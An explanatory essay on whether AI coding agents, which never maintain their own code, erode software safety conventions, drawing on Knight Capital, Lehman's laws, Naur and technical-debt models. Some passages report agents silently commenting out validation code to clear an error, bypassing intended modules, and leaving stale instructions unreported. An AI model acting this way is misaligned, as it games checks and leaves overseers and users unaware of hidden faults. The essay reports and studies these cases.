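# Do AI coding agents that bear no maintenance cost erode the safety conventions of software engineering?

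## What are the safety conventions of software engineering?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code repository, edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task with little supervision. Before agents existed, programmers developed safety conventions, which include writing tests for behaviour that already works, checking data before using it, and making errors visible. Most of these conventions take extra time at first but save time months later, when someone changes the code. An agent never has to maintain the code after finishing its task, so some engineers expect agents to drop the conventions.

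Software engineering's safety conventions are worth having because code can stay in use for years. The opening chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* describes software engineering as "programming integrated over time" and says the reasonable lifespan of code ranges from minutes to decades, a factor of about 100,000. A script that someone runs once needs almost none of the conventions below, while a billing system that runs for twenty years needs nearly all of them.

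### Some vocabulary

A repository is a project's folder and the history of every change to its files. Each saved change is a commit, which records who made it and when. Programmers usually work on a branch, a parallel version of the project, and then open a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can review before anyone merges it into the main version. GitHub, a site that hosts repositories, uses these terms, as does much of the industry.

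An automated test is a small piece of code that runs another piece with a known input and checks the result. Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter of the same Google book, gives the example of a test that has a calculator subtract 5 from 2 and checks that the answer is −3. Many projects run their tests after every commit, a practice programmers call continuous integration.

A regression is the loss of behaviour that used to work and that the software still has to provide. ISTQB (2018), a board that sets qualifications for software testers, defines the term slightly more broadly, as any degradation in quality due to a change. *Everything but the Software* (Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, 2026) uses the narrower definition, under which a feature that an agent never built is a missing feature, not a regression.

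Static analysis tools read code without running it and report possible faults, such as a test that never runs or a calculation whose result is too large to store. In *Definition Of Refactoring*, Fowler (2004) defines refactoring as reorganising a program's internal structure, without altering its observable behaviour, to make it easier to understand and modify.

GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes how one commercial coding agent fits into this routine. The operator, the person or organisation using the agent, assigns it a task. The agent explores the repository, edits code on a branch, runs the tests and other automatic checks in a temporary environment, and can then open a pull request. A session lasts at most 59 minutes. After that, responsibility for the code falls to its maintainers, the people who review, repair and extend the software.

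### Protection that nobody wrote down

A safety convention is a customary engineering practice that prevents failures not covered by the current task's requirements or tests. Implicit safety is protection that code provides without a written requirement or test for it. Programmers often create implicit safety by following safety conventions.

A hypothetical firm sells subscriptions to American customers. Its billing function reads the customer, amount and currency from a payment record and charges the customer's card. If the currency is missing, the function stops and reports an error. The requirements don't include this check. The programmer added its two lines because they thought a charge without a currency made no sense.

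A year later, somebody is asked to make the function shorter and faster. Every record in the tests is in dollars, and so is every record the firm has ever processed, so the rewritten function assumes dollars when the currency is missing. All the existing tests pass. A reviewer of the pull request sees fewer lines and one fewer condition that stops billing.

Months later, another team starts selling in Japan. Its new order form stores prices in yen but mistakenly leaves the currency field empty. The first invoice is for 10,000 yen, well under 100 dollars, but the function charges the customer 10,000 dollars.

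| Payment record | Original function | Rewritten function | Do the tests include it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40, dollars | charges 40 dollars | charges 40 dollars | yes |
| 10,000, yen | charges 10,000 yen | charges 10,000 yen | no |
| 10,000, no currency | stops with an error | charges 10,000 dollars | no |

Nobody noticed at the time of the rewrite because the two versions behave differently only on records without a currency, and neither the tests nor the records that real customers had produced so far included any. Even a very careful team that ran both versions on every past invoice would have found no difference. The task gave no hint either, since it was about length and speed. The difference was harmless until the Japanese order form began to produce records without a currency, and by then the person who had done the rewrite was busy with something else.

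With the original two lines in place, the Japanese team would have seen the error on its first trial invoice and corrected the form that afternoon. A single test that submits a record with no currency and checks for an error would also have been enough. Such a test makes the protection explicit, so anyone who removes those lines learns within minutes that they were needed.

Google's engineers call the general pattern Hyrum's Law, which holds that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, regardless of what its developers promise in the documentation. Google's example is the order in which a program lists the items of an unordered collection. Some languages scramble that order on purpose to keep programmers from relying on it, but some code now relies on the scrambling to generate random numbers. In the billing example, the firm depended on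 the error message without anyone there knowing it.

Software can also pass its checks with a much more obvious fault. Servera Bondroit had a group of agents rebuild a working prototype for a training exercise. After five days and 47 completed issues, the checks were passing but he could not sign in. One check had confirmed that the application turned away visitors who had not signed in, which did not show that a staff member could get in.

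### What the conventions are not

Safety conventions are distinct from maintainability, which is how easily people can understand and change code. Several of the conventions do make code easier to change, but the rewritten billing function is arguably more maintainable than the original even though it lost a protection, because there is less of it to read.

Security concerns deliberate attacks on a system, whereas the problem in the billing function arose because an honest colleague left a field empty. Safety and security share some tools, especially permission checks, and a missing input check that produces a wrong invoice in one program may let an intruder into another.

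Formal safety standards exist for software that can kill people, such as DO-178C for aircraft and IEC 62304 for medical devices. These require manufacturers to document their requirements and keep evidence that the software meets them. Most software has no such standards, and its programmers learn the conventions from colleagues and reviewers. Skipping a convention usually breaks no written rule, so it is hard to say afterwards that anything went wrong in the task itself.

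### The main conventions and the failures they prevent

Regression tests are the most familiar of these conventions. A regression test checks that existing behaviour still works, so that anyone who makes a change that breaks it sees the test fail. At Google, Bender writes, engineers expect others to modify a piece of code dozens of times in its life, and each test joins a shared pool that all of them can use. His main evidence is the web server behind Google Search. In 2005 the project had become slow and unreliable, and at one point the team had to withdraw more than 80% of its releases because of bugs that affected users. The team's technical lead then required tests with every new change. Within a year the number of emergency releases had halved, although the team was making more changes than ever. This is a company's account of one project with no comparison group, and other things may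 have improved in the same year, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance. Google later applied the lesson in a rule that in effect discourages teams from relying on untested behaviour. If a change to shared infrastructure breaks a product and none of the product's automated tests caught the problem, the infrastructure team is not at fault.

Input validation means checking data where it enters a function or a system. The failures it prevents tend to come from callers added after the programmer wrote the check, as with the Japanese order form. Validation is also easy to remove, because a check that rejects data looks like an obstacle to whoever is trying to finish a task. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists a report of an agent that cleared a type error by silently commenting out the validation code.

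A closely related habit is reporting errors instead of hiding them. If a function cannot reach the database of unpaid invoices, it can stop and report the fault, or it can return an empty list and let the program continue. The empty list causes less trouble that day, but somebody who adds up the unpaid invoices at the end of the year gets zero, with no error message to explain it. A function's input and error contract is what it accepts, what it rejects and how it reports failure. Other programmers rely on that contract whether or not anyone has written it down.

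Programmers also try to define a thing once and share that definition instead of copying it. If a tax rate is written in five files, a change in the law takes five edits instead of one, and someone will eventually miss one. Google makes the same point about copying whole libraries. When a security hole is found in the original, the company has to find every vulnerable copy and everyone who uses it. Copying is still sometimes the right choice, especially for short-lived projects. Where two passages have to stay consistent, Google has a tool that lets developers link them and warns when someone changes only one.

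Dead code is code that the program no longer uses. Removing it prevents it from running again by accident after the code around it has changed. Google notes that this can happen when a programmer tries to silence a static analysis warning about dead code by adding a call to it, which sets untested code running. Removal also carries some risk. Google's engineers mostly leave old warnings alone in working code that few people touch, because any fix may introduce a new bug.

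Some correct code looks wrong. For example, a program might wait two seconds before each message to a bank's server because the server loses messages that arrive faster. The wait looks like waste, and the next person who wants more speed will delete it unless the reason is recorded. The simplest record is a comment beside the line. Commit messages and review discussions also work, and GitHub's *About pull requests* lists a history of "what changed and why" as one purpose of pull requests.

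A permission check confirms that users may do what they are trying to do. It usually fails later, when somebody adds a second route to the same data without repeating the check. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin came across this problem in an experiment where agents had to add a read-only view to a small program. A view could block the user from opening a case but still let them approve a handoff, which also changes data. Such a program would pass tests that covered only part of the read-only rule.

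Review by a second person is another convention, and it partly serves to enforce the others. At Google, essentially every change needs the consent of another engineer before it enters the codebase. It also needs approval from someone who owns that part of the code, who will want to know whether the change adds to the team's technical debt (extra future work that a quick solution creates). Google accepts that this slows its engineers down. It says the main benefit is learning whether anyone besides the author understands the change, which the author can't find out alone, rather than finding bugs. Review also affects what authors do before they submit a change. According to Google's chapter, many engineers would otherwise put off missing tests, intending to write them later.

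Companies have automated some of this. Google, for example, can block a change that arrives without a test file, but this check cannot detect whether anyone thought of the missing currency.

### Knight Capital, 2012

People drop these conventions too, sometimes at enormous cost. Knight Capital Americas was a stockbroker that accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than 460 million dollars after code it had stopped using years earlier began to run again. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the regulator's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

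The code belonged to SMARS, the system that sent Knight's orders to the market. SMARS took in a large "parent" order and sent out smaller "child" orders to fill it. An old feature of SMARS, Power Peg, relied on a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders without stopping if anything switched it on, though nothing did for seven years.

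In the summer of 2012 Knight prepared new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe as long as Knight deleted Power Peg at the same time, which it meant to do. But a technician installing the new code missed one of eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

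On the morning of the launch, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering some 397 million shares, at an average loss of around 10 million dollars a minute.

Knight lacked several protections that might have limited the damage. It did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it, and had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During trading,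 the technology team tried to repair the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the whole event, and a retest in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. Knight skipped both even though it stood to bear the entire loss, so having to pay for neglect does not guarantee that a firm will prevent it. On top of the trading loss, Knight paid a penalty of 12 million dollars in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule. Knight had also had a different kind of warning in October 2011, when test data from a weekend drill got into live trading and cost it nearly 7.5 million dollars. It fixed the system responsible but did not look more broadly at whether its other systems could send erroneous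 orders.

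## What happens to software when upkeep is neglected?

Knight Capital's Power Peg code worked when Knight stopped using it, and became dangerous only after Knight changed the program around it. In 1969, Meir Lehman began a study at IBM of how programs change over time. He proposed three "laws of software evolution" in 1974, based on records of successive releases of OS/360, an IBM operating system. By 1996 there were eight laws.

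### Lehman's laws

The laws apply only to what Lehman called E-type programs, which deal with some activity in the real world. The billing function in the previous section is E-type. What it should do depends on where the firm sells and in which currencies, and both change without anybody touching the code. People who use such a program also think of more things it could do. A function that sorts a list of numbers is not E-type, because its specification never changes and the work is over once the function meets it.

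Three of the laws describe what happens without upkeep. Under the law of continuing change, an E-type program becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. Under the law of increasing complexity, each round of changes makes the program more complex unless somebody works to prevent it. Under the law of declining quality, the program will seem to get worse unless people rigorously maintain it and adapt it to its surroundings.

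Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997), in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, tested the laws on Fastwire, a financial transaction system that grew from 977 modules (units of code) to 2,699 over 21 releases. They fitted a formula with a single constant, E:

predicted size of a release = predicted size of the one before + E ÷ (predicted size of the one before)²

Under this formula, the same effort adds only a quarter as many modules once a program has doubled in size. Lehman and colleagues took the slowdown as a sign of growing complexity. When they estimated E from only the first six releases, their predictions for the sizes of all 21 were off by about 75 modules on average.

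That is a good fit for a formula with one constant, but a straight line through all the data fitted about as well. The largest jump in Fastwire's history, 381 modules, came at the twentieth release, when the formula predicts slow growth. Nobody measured complexity directly, and a product may also grow more slowly because its customers already have most of what they want.

Open-source software later gave researchers far more data. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed four decades of research, including nine main sets of results on open-source projects.

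| Law | Fastwire, 1997 | Nine sets of open-source results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing change | supported | all nine support it |
| Increasing complexity | supported indirectly | one supports it, eight contradict it at least partly |
| Declining quality | no data either way | one supports it, three contradict it, five give no verdict |

Only a qualitative review of eight projects supported all three laws. Much of the evidence against the law of increasing complexity is as indirect as Lehman's evidence for it. Several researchers reasoned that growing complexity should slow a project's growth, then found projects, including the Linux kernel, that were growing faster over time.

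Israeli and Feitelson measured complexity in Linux in 2010 and found that the average per function was falling because developers kept adding small functions. If a program has ten functions with 20 possible routes through each, and somebody adds ninety with 2 routes each, the average drops from 20 to 3.8, even though the original ten are as hard to read as before.

The word "unless" makes the second law even harder to test. Lehman predicted rising complexity only where nobody works against it, and many people do that work on a successful project like Linux. A fall in complexity could mean that the law is wrong or that the maintainers did their job. A researcher has to measure the upkeep as well as the code to tell which. A simulation that Woodside published in 1980 did treat upkeep separately, balancing "progressive" work, which adds features, against "antiregressive" work, which keeps a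 program well structured and documented.

Pirzada's 1988 thesis on the UNIX operating system hints that upkeep tends to be neglected under commercial pressure, which Pirzada blamed for the deterioration of the commercial versions. Their growth slowed, as Lehman had predicted, while the research and academic versions kept growing quickly. The three families differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that commercial pressure was the cause, but the explanation fits what programmers say about deadlines.

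### Fifteen years of a telephone switch

*Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) draws on a record of every change made over more than fifteen years to the software of a telephone switch, which over 10,000 developers had worked on. It defines decayed code as code that is harder to change than it should be, judging by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. Code can therefore be correct and still be decayed. It can also become more valuable as it decays, because the changes that add the features customers want also cause the decay.

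The analysis covered one subsystem of about 2,500 files. The share of changes that touched more than one file rose from under 2% in 1989 to over 5% in 1996. Such changes tend to be harder, since the programmer has to understand each file and how the files fit together. Over the same period, two groups of modules that programmers had mostly changed separately merged into one. Features that the designers had not foreseen may have caused this. For instance, the designers of many telephone switches assumed that a subscriber's phone stays in one place, which was no longer true once there were mobile phones.

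Eick and colleagues also tried to predict which modules would need the most repairs over the next two years. Their best model added up each module's past changes, giving large changes more weight and cutting each change's weight by about half every year. Adding a module's length or complexity to the model did not improve its predictions. In a weaker model, code that was a year older than otherwise similar code had about two-thirds as many faults. In this system, faults were much more closely related to recent change than to age.

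The decay was fairly mild. Even in 1996, roughly 95% of changes stayed within one file, and some of the spread of changes across files came from the subsystem's growth. Data on programmers' hours existed for only 54 features, too few to show much about effort, although features that touched more files tended to take more of it. Eick and colleagues wrote that "evidence of dramatic, widespread decay is lacking", and the company could still add features after fifteen years. But this was a successful product with code inspections and strict quality standards, so it's a poor guide to what happens when a team neglects upkeep.

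### People who do not understand the program

In *Software Aging* (1994), the computer scientist David Parnas gave two causes for this kind of deterioration. The first is that owners fail to adapt a program to new needs. Parnas had written a program in 1960 that would still have done its job perfectly on the right computer, but nobody would have wanted to use it. The second, which he called "ignorant surgery", is that people change a program without understanding the idea behind its design.

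When someone changes a program without understanding its design, later maintainers have to know both the original design and the exception to it. After many such changes, the original designers no longer understand the program, and the people who made the changes never did. Parnas added that the easiest way to add a feature is to write new code beside the old, because the old code is hard to follow. The program then grows, and the next change requires searching through more code.

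Leaving a program alone doesn't prevent ageing, since that brings on the first kind. Parnas recommended confining the parts most likely to change within small areas of code, keeping precise documentation, and having every design approved by somebody responsible for the product's long-term future. He thought programmers and managers neglected these practices because they didn't help with the next release. His paper draws on experience and has no measurements, but the telephone data fit his account reasonably well.

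Naur (1985) went further in *Programming as Theory Building*, arguing that the main product of programming is the programmers' "theory" of the program rather than the code. By this he meant their ability to explain how the program relates to the world, justify each part of it and see how a new demand fits in. Seeing how a demand fits requires recognizing which situations are alike, a skill Naur believed nobody could reduce to written rules.

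One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and the first group's advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, ignoring features that the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

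Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He thought documents alone could not restore the theory, and he preferred to let a new team solve the problem from scratch.

A coding agent that starts each session with no memory of the last is always in the second group's position, often with no first group to ask. Taken literally, Naur's view implies that a program built and maintained only by such agents is dead from its first day, which seems too strong. Human teams lose members too, and although Naur thought rebuilding a theory was slow and frustrating work for people, an agent can read thousands of lines in minutes. His argument that written rules are not enough also has less force against an agent, which doesn't work from a fixed list of rules either.

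Naur's point does apply to reasons that nobody recorded. If the only person who knew that a bank's server loses messages sent too quickly has left without writing it down, an agent cannot learn it from the repository. Tests can preserve some of this knowledge. In the experiment by Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, a test written in an earlier session still constrained how an agent built the ninth feature.

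*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) extends Lehman's and Naur's concerns to agents under the name "agentic entropy", a gradual drift from the intended design. In its example, a user asks an agent to speed up a product catalogue. The agent stores results for reuse, but fetches them straight from the database, bypassing the module that is supposed to handle all such requests. The tests pass and the catalogue is faster. The paper also warns that developers who leave such work to agents lose their understanding of the system and so become less likely to notice the next violation. This is plausible, but the paper has no data on how often it happens.

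### Debt

Most programmers discuss neglected upkeep in terms of debt, a comparison Ward Cunningham made in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report on a system for managing investments. He wrote, "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it by rewriting the code. The principal is the work of putting the code right, and until the team does that work, every minute programmers spend on code that is not quite right counts as interest.

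A hypothetical shop advertises free delivery on orders of 50 dollars or more. The website, phone app, invoices, refund calculator and monthly accounts all have to apply this rule. A programmer spends one hour pasting it into all five places, instead of three hours writing it once and connecting all five to it. The programmer mistakenly writes "more than 50", so a customer who spends exactly 50 dollars is charged for delivery and complains.

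With a single shared rule, the correction takes an hour. With five copies, it takes an hour to find them all and half an hour to fix and test each one, for a total of three and a half hours. The interest on each correction is therefore the extra two and a half hours.

| Total hours spent | One shared rule | Five copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First version | 3 | 1 |
| After one correction | 4 | 4.5 |
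| After three corrections | 6 | 11.5 |

The first correction uses up the two hours the programmer saved. Suppose merging the copies at that point would take four hours. Merging is worthwhile if the shop expects two or more further changes to the rule, which would add at least five hours of interest, but not if it expects only one. The table's figures also hold only if the maintainer finds every copy. If they miss the one in the refund calculator, customers get the wrong refunds, which may cost far more than a few hours of programming.

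The shop pays this interest only when it changes the rule, while a bank charges interest on a loan every month. Fowler warns in *Technical Debt* that the metaphor often misleads people because loans work differently. He also believes shortcuts stop saving time within weeks rather than months, though he calls the underlying idea a hypothesis.

A more serious problem is that the developers who take on technical debt may not be the ones who deal with its consequences. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes companies whose best programmers write a system and then hand it to lower-paid colleagues to maintain. The original programmers get credit for speed and may have left before the problems appear. Sometimes the users suffer, losing time and work. A coding agent is an extreme case because it bears none of the consequences.

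Some technical debt never needs to be fixed. Almost every working system contains flaws that are not worth fixing, and all of a system's debt disappears when its owner retires it. The University of California, Berkeley, declined to spend a million dollars upgrading an e-mail system because it planned to replace the system within 12 months. In November 2011 two disks failed during a period of heavy use, and the system went down. If the system had lasted until its replacement, the university would probably have saved the million dollars.

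Steve Freeman, a software consultant, prefers to compare technical debt to selling an option without owning the underlying shares. The seller collects a small fee now and usually owes nothing more, but the possible loss has no limit. This comparison suits the safety conventions better than a loan does. Five copies of a rule add a little work to every change, as interest on a loan would, but a missing currency check does no harm until it turns 10,000 yen into 10,000 dollars.

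### Measuring the cost

The best-known figures on the effects of poor code come from *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022), a study of 30,737 files in 39 private codebases. It combined results from CodeScene, a code analysis tool, with each project's change history and its records in Jira, a program teams use to track faults and requests. Low-quality code had 15 times as many defects as high-quality code, and resolving an issue in it took 124% more development time on average, so a ten-hour job would take more than 22 hours. The longest times to resolve an issue were nine times as long, which makes delivery dates harder to predict.

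Tornhill works for CodeScene, which makes the tool and benefits if managers believe that poor code is expensive. The figures may still be right, and access to 39 private codebases is hard to get by other means. But the study is observational. The most complicated parts of a business may lead to both tangled code and slow repairs, in which case tidying the code would save less than the 124% figure suggests. Programmers may also change some files far more often than others. In the telephone data, the history of changes predicted faults so well that adding measures of complexity didn't improve the predictions. Tornhill and Borg give good reason to think that work in poor code is slow, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much a company would gain by cleaning it up.

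### What would count against decay?

If a team starts adding code twice as fast and spends less time on upkeep, it should get more done at first, as Cunningham allowed. Later, if these theories are right, equally difficult changes should take longer, touch more files and break more things. Faults may rise even if each change is as good as before, because the team will have made more changes recently. Naur would also expect fewer people to be able to explain why the code is the way it is.

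It's hard to say how soon this would happen. The spread of changes in the telephone switch took about seven years to emerge. But Eick and colleagues attributed decay to changes in the code, not to age, and Lehman counted releases instead of months. A team whose agents make several years' worth of changes in one year might therefore see the effects within that year.

Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin look for two signs of decay over a series of changes, which are the loss of behaviour that used to work and rising cost or failure. They would count stable behaviour as evidence against decay, at least under the conditions tested, and a single regression as weak evidence for it. More warnings or duplicated lines would not be enough to establish decay unless later changes also became harder. The changes compared must be of similar difficulty, because a mature product may attract harder requests.

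Researchers would also need to know how much upkeep took place. If agents write tests and tidy the code as they go, a lack of decay would reflect well on the agents but would not contradict Lehman's laws. The theories would be seriously challenged if a team measurably cut its upkeep, kept adding features for dozens of releases, and found that later changes cost no more and failed no more often. Agents might also work as well in tangled code as in tidy code, in which case complexity could keep rising, as Lehman predicted, without making the software much more expensive to change.

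## Does it matter that an agent never pays for maintenance?

Lehman expected software to decay only where nobody works to prevent it, so it matters why programmers do that work. One old answer is that they are lazy. Larry Wall, the designer of the programming language Perl, listed laziness, impatience and hubris as the three great virtues of a programmer. His book *Programming Perl*, quoted in *Virtues of a Good Programmer*, defines laziness as the quality that makes people "go to great effort to reduce overall energy expenditure". Lazy programmers write tools that save labour, and they document them to avoid answering questions later. Wall said in Big Think's interview *Hobbits Would Make Great Programmers* that the list began as "sort of a joke".

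In his April 2026 essay *The peril of laziness lost*, Bryan Cantrill, a co-founder of the computer maker Oxide, argues that people look for simple designs because their time is limited and they don't want to waste it on the consequences of clumsy ones. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system at the core of a coding agent, is under no such pressure. "Work costs nothing to an LLM," he writes, and he expects LLMs to keep piling up code unless somebody stops them.

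Cantrill's example is the investor Garry Tan, who boasted of producing 37,000 lines of code a day with AI. DTrace, a tool Cantrill helped create for observing running programs, has about 60,000 lines in total. An engineer called Gregorein examined Tan's website and found that loading it fetched several test harnesses, a stray text editor and eight versions of the same logo, one of them an empty file. Cantrill concedes that all of this can be fixed. People have also built plenty of bloated websites without AI, so the example illustrates his argument but is weak evidence for it.

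Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, responded with an example from his own programming. While adding a feature to his music playlist program one evening, he got frustrated at how long it was taking and considered giving the job to an agent. On reflection, he realised he was building something he didn't need, and he finished the task in a couple of dozen lines. He wondered whether an agent would have made the same mistake and whether he would have approved the result. Using an agent would have spared him the frustration that made him think again.

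Cantrill is writing about simplicity, though, and laziness works against many safety conventions. People in a hurry skip tests because tests are work. If work takes an agent no effort, it has no reason to skip a regression test or an input check, and it might write far more of them than a person would. His argument is more worrying for the conventions that keep a program small, such as defining a thing once and deleting dead code.

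### From laziness to safety conventions

The broader worry about agents needs a longer argument:

1. Programmers keep safety conventions because they expect to pay later if they don't.
2. A coding agent never pays.
3. Nothing else gives an agent a reason to keep the conventions.
4. Agents will therefore drop them.

In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, the developer Zechner (2026) makes a similar argument. Zechner thinks people eventually clean up their mistakes because they hate the pain the mistakes cause. People also write slowly, which limits how many mistakes they can add in a day. A group of agents feels no pain and can write 20,000 lines of code in a few hours, so small errors that would be harmless on their own build up before anyone notices.

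The argument also depends on the assumption that keeping a convention has some immediate disadvantage for the agent. Otherwise, the agent would have no more reason to delete a currency check than to keep it.

### How much of the cost must the decider bear?

Suppose a convention costs *c* hours now and saves *s* hours a month for *T* months. The person who decides whether to keep it bears a share λ (the Greek letter lambda) of the later cost. Keeping the convention pays for that person when

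*c* < λ × *s* × *T*

If a regression test takes two hours to write and saves a quarter of an hour a month for two years, it saves six hours, and the project gains four. The programmer who writes the test gains only if λ is more than one third, because a third of six hours is two hours.

The quarter of an hour saved each month is an average. A regression test saves nothing in most months but occasionally prevents a long repair. For example, a test with a one in a hundred chance each month of preventing a 25-hour repair saves an average of a quarter of an hour a month.

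Suppose an agent can write the test in three minutes. That is about 0.8% of six hours, so someone who will do only 1% of the later work still has a reason to ask for the test.

| Who decides | Share of later cost | Time saved for the decider | Worth two hours? | Worth three minutes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sole maintainer of the code | 100% | 6 hours | yes | yes |
| Programmer who leaves after six months | 25% | 1.5 hours | no | yes |
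| One of fifty people who share the maintenance equally | 2% | 7 minutes | no | yes |
| Contractor who never sees the code again | 0% | none | no | no |

Cheap labour therefore lowers the cost of keeping conventions as well as the cost of producing code. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about agents, similarly suggests that when developers feel something is not worth the time, they try giving it to an agent anyway, since the worst outcome is a few wasted tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors charge for). His list of what good code needs still includes errors that help future maintainers understand what went wrong.

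Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, reach much the same conclusion from a theory of start-ups. In their model a firm can build a product robustly or take a shortcut that it will have to put right only if the product succeeds. The shortcut makes sense when

extra cost of the robust version > δ × [*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *R*]

where *p* is the chance of success, *D* is the cost of putting the shortcut right, *R* is the extra value that the firm could recover from robust code if the product failed, and δ discounts future costs. If the robust version costs two hours more, the repair would take six, and we ignore discounting and recovery, the shortcut makes sense when the chance of success is below one third. A cost that never arrives affects the decision in the same way as a cost that somebody else pays. When code becomes cheap, the left side of the inequality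 shrinks and the firm has less reason to take shortcuts.

Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari present no data, and their paper also gives a reason for caution. They distinguish debt that a firm owes only if it succeeds from hazards that can do harm at any time, such as an unprotected database. They expect teams with fast agents to take on more shortcuts of both kinds without stopping to tell them apart. The missing currency check is a hazard, because it can overcharge a customer whether or not the firm succeeds.

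The 0.8% figure may be too low for two more reasons. First, the person who asked for the test may have to read it. If they spend 20 minutes checking it, the total time rises to 23 minutes and the required share to 6.4%, which is more than one of fifty equal maintainers would have. Second, agents may also make repairs faster. If an agent writes tests and makes repairs 40 times faster than a person, the test takes three minutes and saves nine, so the required share is back at one third. But the agent's speed doesn't reduce the harm to an overcharged customer.

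### Externalities and moral hazard

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. In the model, the externality is the share of the later cost that the decider doesn't bear. People who bear less than a third of the later cost will skip the two-hour test, even though skipping it makes the project worse off.

Moral hazard, a related problem, arises when someone takes less care because others will bear the loss and cannot easily see how much care that person took. An operator who accepts a working feature from an agent usually can't tell whether it considered the missing currency. But moral hazard requires someone who weighs costs and sees that others will pay for carelessness. A firm that uses agents to write software for a client can be in that position, as can the agent's vendor. A vendor that charges by the token might even earn more from code that takes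 longer to change, although its customers could leave for a competitor.

Some evidence suggests that the burden moves to other people. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites an enterprise where AI tools roughly doubled the number of pull requests per engineer, and the load on each remaining human reviewer roughly doubled too. It also cites Storey's argument that AI redistributes debt instead of removing it. Some of the debt ends up as gaps in a team's understanding of its own program, or as reasons nobody wrote down.

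### People who escape the cost too

Many programmers write tests even when others will do most or all of the maintenance. When fifty people share maintenance equally, one who spends two hours writing a test saves only seven minutes of their own later work. Programmers who change jobs leave their old code to others. If people kept conventions only to spare themselves later work, many in both positions would have dropped them long ago.

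Rules and colleagues seem to account for much of the safety practice that the argument attributes to self-interest. The engineers of Google's web server had to deal with its bugs, but testing became routine only after their technical lead required it.

Contractors are a harder case, because they may never see the code again. In *Write Human Maintainable Code in the Age of AI Agents*, the software consultancy Atomic Object counts a codebase that the client's developers can maintain as part of what it delivers, and it doesn't think those developers should need an agent for simple maintenance. The firm has an obvious interest in presenting itself this way, but that interest also partly explains why it would care about maintainability, since clients who inherit messy code are unlikely to hire it again or recommend it.

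The maintenance cost still matters. Zechner believes large companies' code deteriorates because the pain is spread over so many people that no one suffers enough to fix it. He thinks these companies take years to reach a level of complexity that two people with agents can reach within weeks. If he is right, agents mostly speed up a failure that large organisations already had.

The pressures that keep a contractor careful apply to agents to different degrees. Reviewers can reject an agent's pull request just as they can a person's, if they have time to read it. An agent has no career to protect, but its vendor has a reputation and may lose customers. In place of professional habits, an agent has whatever habits the model learned in training.

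An operator that keeps its own code also has a strong interest in how much maintenance that code needs. James Shore's *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* models a team for which each month of coding creates ten days of maintenance in the first year and five days in every later year. Within 31 months, the team spends more than half its time on maintenance. Suppose the team adopts an agent after three years and doubles its output. The gain disappears after about five months if each piece of code needs twice as much maintenance as before, and after 19 months if it needs the same amount. Shore concludes that a team that doubles its output has to halve the maintenance each piece of code needs.

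Shore made up these estimates to illustrate the point and invites readers to change them. He also notes that an agent could help by making maintenance faster. But in his model, the slowdown can take a long time to appear. An operator could be responsible for all the later maintenance, choose agents rationally based on their results so far, and still be satisfied for a year and a half with one that would make the team slower in the long run.

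### Later runs inherit the cost

An agent never bears maintenance costs, but setting λ to zero for it is a little misleading, because an agent does not weigh its own future costs at all. A contractor with a share of zero compares two hours of work with no benefit and skips the work. For an agent, any effect of not bearing the costs has to come through its training, its instructions or the operator's choices.

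Agents do run into the consequences of earlier work. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) points out that an agent's change becomes part of the repository that later maintenance must build on. A later run then takes more steps, and the operator pays for the tokens. But nothing links this extra work to the run that caused it.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) gives a small example involving the instruction files that many projects keep for agents. The experiment left outdated lines in these files. Agents followed an outdated test command almost every time and an outdated procedure in about two thirds of runs, but never followed an outdated code location. They generally recovered from the resulting problems, but they mentioned where the wrong path had come from in only 2 of 133 runs.

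A person who lost ten minutes to a wrong instruction might well correct it, if only out of irritation. The correction takes one edit, and without it every later run that reaches the line may waste the same effort. Nobody had asked these agents to maintain the instructions, so the experiment measured only what they do by default. An agent might report such errors reliably if the operator told it to. Otherwise, the paper argues, the agent's recovery from an error hides the problem from the people who could fix it.

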